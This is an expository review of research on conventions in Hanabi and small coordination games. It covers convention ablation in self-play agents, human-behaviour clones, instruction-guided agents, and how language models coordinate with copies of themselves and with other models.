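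Other trained agents have used indirect reference, as the Other-Play agent did with its "play your fifth card" code, so an agent can invent the general idea during self-play. But it can't work out from the rules which card a particular group of people has agreed on.

### What happens when agents lose a convention

To measure how much conventions help, Fukushima and Puphal blocked them in level-5 agents. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the software removed that move and the agent made its next-best one. Blocking any common move does some harm, so for comparison they also blocked random plays equally often.

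When neither agent could play a card immediately after a colour hint, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents often made the same play a turn later. The share of their plays that used cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those cards nearly tripled. When the agents could never play a card knowing only its colour, their average score fell by 5.77 points.

The next test used the eight narrower situations that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each one separately add up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. The largest single loss, 0.39 points, was mostly ordinary disruption, since blocking random plays at the same rate lowered the score by 0.27. The agents can probably replace one blocked convention with another until the substitutes are blocked too. Testing conventions one at a time would therefore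 understate their combined importance.

The agents couldn't retrain, so these figures probably overstate the harm a permanent ban would do. This method also can't measure the value of indirect reference, because the agents hardly use it. They evidently don't need it to score well with each other, since level 5 averages 24.16 points in self-play, while the human pairs averaged 18.5, counting lost games as zero. An agent would need it mainly to understand people who use it.

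### What clones keep

An agent could in principle learn indirect reference by imitating people. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 human games and, for comparison, another on the same amount of level-5 play. The human clone lost all its lives in every game it played with a copy of itself, so they tested both clones with a level-5 partner.

The human clone learned the common convention. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint touched it, its gap was +59.9 points, slightly more than level 5's +56.8. But its gap for indirect reference was −5.7 points after colour hints and −8.1 after rank hints. When it played its newest card without any hint about that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning at this scale keeps frequent conventions and loses rare ones. The clone of level-5 play largely kept level 5's pattern.

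The choice of partner makes the result for indirect reference hard to interpret. Level-5 agents don't give finesse hints, so a person who responded to their hints with finesse plays would probably fail too. The comparison clone didn't have this problem because its partner was the agent it had learned from. A fairer test would pair the human clone with a partner that gives finesse hints, or check its choices in positions from human games.

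More data may also help. The correlation between the pattern of gaps in a clone of level-5 play and that of its source rose from 0.842 with 1,858 games to 0.967 with 20,000. Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies learned from far more games than this human clone, but nobody has tested them for individual conventions. If they rarely use indirect reference, their leaderboard overstates how well off-belief learning works with people, because its agents would receive fewer of the hints they can't interpret.

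### Taught players and other players

The human pairs seem to have brought their conventions with them instead of developing them together. Even near-strangers, who had played one game together and appeared in at most two games in the collection, had a gap of +22.1 points, compared with +26.6 for pairs with at least five games together. In the opening, before partners could learn much from each other's play, people had a gap of +18.3, compared with +6.8 for level 5.

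These results may not apply to people who never studied the H-Group system. Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern in a second collection of 1,858 games, with a correlation of 0.97. But those games came from the same website and community, and the collection included only games with good enough scores. The website's records also aren't enough to rule out outside information, such as chat or a telling pause before a hint, which would break the third condition for a zero gap.

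The two papers are recent preprints that share a first author, software, and their main collection of human games, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

Some evidence suggests that people can work out indirect reference without a manual. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls that his friends at a summer maths camp played casually and with little strategy, but already had "some form of a Finesse-type blind play". This is one player's memory of an unusually mathematical group, but if it is typical, people may find the idea fairly easily and mainly need to be taught the details.

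Those details differ between communities. A *bluff* is a hint that looks like a finesse but gets a teammate to play a different useful card from the one it implies. According to a contributor to Board Game Arena's *Post changes in the Hanabi forum before editing*, players on that site can bluff someone who isn't sitting next to them, which the H-Group does not allow.

When human conventions are written down in a manual, designers can give them to an agent directly. *Augmenting the Action Space with Conventions* (Bredell, 2024) adds existing human conventions to the moves an agent can choose from, including sequences that span several turns, and reports better performance. This avoids having to find rare conventions in thousands of games, but the designer still has to know which manual the agent's future partners have read.

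## Whether language models already share human conventions

Language models may already have learned human conventions from the writing they were trained on, which probably includes Hanabi guides and arguments between players about what a hint meant. They can start playing a new game from its written rules, without the self-play that gives each colour hint a meaning only the training partners share. Other-Play agents treat "red" and "blue" as interchangeable, but a language model can use the meanings of names and anything else in the description that would stand out to a person. Two models trained on similar writing might then pick the same thing as each other and as people. If they don't, someone can tell them which convention to use.

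### An instruction in place of human games

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, tried that last idea on reinforcement learning agents. They first tested it in a game called Say-Select. Five balls lie on a table, each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table, now worth −1. Many codes would earn a perfect score, but the obvious one is for Bob to pick up the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number.

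The designer writes an instruction for Bob, such as "Select the same number as Alice". A program describes the situation and the possible moves in words, and a language model estimates how well each move $a$ fits the instruction. In one version of the method, the agent then prefers the move that maximizes

$$Q(a) + \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected score and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ comes from the language model. Cicero chooses its orders by a formula of the same form, with a model of human play where this one has an instructed language model. In Hanabi, the language model only judges whether a move fits, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta}$ if it does and to 1 if it doesn't. A fitting move therefore gets a bonus of $\lambda\beta$ points, and the agent ignores the instruction only when another move is worth more than that.

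Agents still need reinforcement learning to play well. A language model with about six billion parameters could not work out when to stop in Say-Select. In Hanabi, different instructions produced agents that were about equally strong but played differently, and people did significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction. A written instruction can thus help both partners follow the same convention. But the researchers chose the instruction and told people what it was, so the trial doesn't show that a language model knows which convention people would use unprompted.

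### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested language models playing on their own, with no training in the game. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and the game so far, and chooses one move at a time. A *code agent* reads the rules once and writes a program for both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told the models that their partners would come from independent developers and asked them to get the best possible score with those partners.

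In a within-model pairing, text agents are copies of the same model, one in each role, and code agents are two programs that the same model wrote separately. A between-model pairing combines different models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The table gives the percentage of games in which text agents failed badly when playing with copies of themselves. The columns marked "with" show the effect of adding a written statement of coordination principles to both prompts, a remedy described below.

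| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok, with | GPT-5.2 | GPT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal an animal or pay to show it | 53 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| The same, permuted signals | Do so without the sender seeing the signal | 8 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best code | 23 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
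| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, with two equally good codes | 21 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold both for long | 14 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other at a narrow spot | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix Game | Meet on one of several equal payoffs | 34 | 3 | 22 | 16 |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers that each player sees numbered differently | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

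The names of actions and cards sometimes helped a great deal. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player can choose A or C to signal card 1 or card 2, or choose B, which guarantees 8 points if the partner responds sensibly. Matching A with 1 and C with 2 can earn 10 points, but so can the reverse, so methods such as Other-Play choose B and score 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2.

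Text agents also did well in Hint-Guess, a game in which the hinter shows one of their own cards to indicate a card in the guesser's hand. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the hinter holds 1A and 3C, and the target is 2B. The hinter can show 3C, since they would have shown 1A if they had meant 1A. Hayler and colleagues paired four models with each other in four kinds of situation, some of which called for this sort of inference. The hinters always gave the hint that people favour in three of the situations, and did so 94% of the time in the hardest.

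A model could still misread a simple hint by overcomplicating it. Grok 4.1 Fast once showed a 1B to indicate a 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had devised a code in which 1B stood for another card. Code agents regularly made this kind of mistake and played Hint-Guess badly.

### Two natural meanings for one light

Cat and Dog has no such helpful names. Alice can give up points to show Bob the animal, which leaves the pair with a safe 5 points, or she can signal without losing any by using a light that has no agreed meaning.

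In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that neither signal was inherently better and that removing the wall was safe. It still chose the light, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called it "the natural convention" for "on" to mean dog, because turning on a light seemed like an active warning, and didn't consider bailing out for half a point.

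Both models were trying to avoid the cost of removing the wall, but the gamble is worth taking only if agreement is very likely. If the players' codes match with probability $p$ and Bob always guesses, they average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which exceeds 5 only when $p$ is above 75%. Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently and so did well with its own copy, much as a self-play agent does. With other models it fell well short of 5.

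A later test used Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. The 12 pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points, though each pairing played only five games. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 5 points in every game as Alice, apparently by always removing the wall.

The code agents show the gap between self-play and cross-play more clearly. Their programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles, 2.41 with another program by the same model and −0.51 with another model's program. Even two programs by the same model may not agree. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always scored 10 with each other, but Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.5, though each figure comes from only three pairs of programs. Many programs put each pair of words in order and matched the words by position, but they disagreed about the order. Some put cat before dog and on before off, which matches "cat" with "on". Others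 treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matches "cat" with "off".

### New names, another language and a copy as partner

If the models had a fixed interpretation of a light, small changes to the wording shouldn't affect how often they use it. Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, which leaves the payoffs unchanged. The GPT models removed the wall more often after this change, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Translating the whole game into German made Qwen3-14B even more likely to end the game immediately. Translation can also reverse a program's code if the code depends on alphabetical order, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

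Telling a text agent that its partner was an identical copy didn't help, even though a copy presumably finds the same things natural. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal. When the two smaller models saw a dog, they removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from over 95%. They also guessed more often as Bob. The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, but they didn't use one consistently.

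### Larger models and longer reasoning

Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had found the safe solution in the original game, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light for both animals. More reasoning could also lower scores. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often assumed that a convention already existed. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort have standard errors of about one point and show no clear trend.

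Newer models gave a different pattern. This table shows how often each removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee better play, at least in a game where playing well depends on recognising that no convention exists.

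### A human convention that only one player followed

Text agents also played a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. One failure involved a human convention, the "Good Touch Principle", under which players should hint only cards the team will eventually play.

GPT-5.2 held two 1s. The older one was yellow and useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. An earlier hint had identified this older card as a 1. The newly drawn one was red and playable. Gemini 3 Pro hinted all the 1s so that GPT-5.2 would play the red one. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a cooperative partner wouldn't hint a useless card, so both must be playable. It played the yellow 1 and lost the team's only life.

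GPT-5.2 thus used a convention from human play, as the case for language models predicts, but it wrongly assumed that its partner followed the convention too. It also needed a rule for which of the two cards to play first. Playing the newest one would have saved the game, and *The Convention Gap* lists that habit among human players' likely rules.

A person who knew the Good Touch Principle would probably not have given Gemini's hint, so GPT-5.2 might do better with such a person than with Gemini. But it would make the same mistake with a beginner. Overall, the text agents scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that agents trained with a large entropy bonus have reached in this version of the game.

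### A shared statement of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that every developer adds to their agent's prompt. Under their hand-written version, the agent must reject a plan if an equivalent signalling code could replace the plan's own, or if the players could swap roles that the plan assigns arbitrarily. This is close to Other-Play's principle, expressed in words and without a list of relabellings.

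The statement worked completely for text agents in Cat and Dog, where all 16 pairings of the four later models, including each model paired with its own copy, scored exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games was less reliable. The statement also lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five.

Those failure rates don't show that the statement also lowered some scores. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players can try out a code in the first round and keep it if it works. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the statement, but with it both took the safe 5 points in each of the ten rounds and scored 50. Code agents also lost a useful convention in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where their average between models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, less than the safe choice guarantees. The statement brought no improvement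 in the small version of Hanabi.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise such statements, keeping those that raised the scores of Grok 4.1 Fast's programs in two of the games. The winning statement recommends actions that make sense under several interpretations by the partner. It improved Grok's results as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, but improved other models' programs only modestly.

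The remedy assumes that independent developers will agree on one statement, and in the tests both players had it. The statement should still help somewhat when one player doesn't have it, since anyone can name an animal they can see once Alice removes the wall. But if the player without the statement is Alice and she uses the light, a Bob who follows the statement will bail out for half a point.

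### Full Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models in full Hanabi with two to five players, mostly in teams of copies of the same model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed each card's possible identities and gave general strategy advice. Specialised agents reach about 24 in the two-player game. The language-model teams also kept their points after losing all their lives, so their scores are higher than they would be under strict scoring.

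Nearly all the models without extended reasoning scored lower when given the fuller prompt with advice, so a model that can read a guide cannot necessarily play by it. However, the prompt changed several things at once, and the experiment did not test a published system such as the H-Group's.

To test cross-play, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok-3-mini or only o4-mini averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points respectively, and the mixed teams scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this result with the collapse of self-play agents when paired with unfamiliar partners, but they tested only one pair of models. These agents may also have had few precise conventions to disagree about. First-level off-belief agents, which take hints literally, also lose almost nothing in cross-play. Both models often failed to track what players knew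 about their cards, which could limit a team's score whether or not its conventions matched.

In Hanabi, the small model Qwen3-4B rarely gave early hints about 1s until Ramesh and colleagues trained it on games played by two stronger models. It then gave these hints reliably and played the hinted cards. General training on text had apparently not taught it this basic habit.

### Human partners

Of these studies, only Hu and Sadigh's paired people with the agent, and that agent had learned Hanabi by reinforcement learning. The others compare models with people who played among themselves. In Hint-Guess, text agents matched the human average of 0.75 from earlier research. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 human Hanabi results from BoardGameGeek and found that the best models reached about the lower quartile. Neither comparison measures how well a person and a model would play together.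 Games with human proxies would at least test a model with human-like hints.

Failures between models give some information about people. If Gemini 3 Pro takes a light to mean cat and GPT-5.2 takes it to mean dog, they can't both agree with the same person. Success is harder to interpret. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that matched the signals "circle" and "square" to the levers "blue" and "red" by alphabetical order. Another model could easily do the same, but a person looking at the shapes and colours might never think of alphabetical order.
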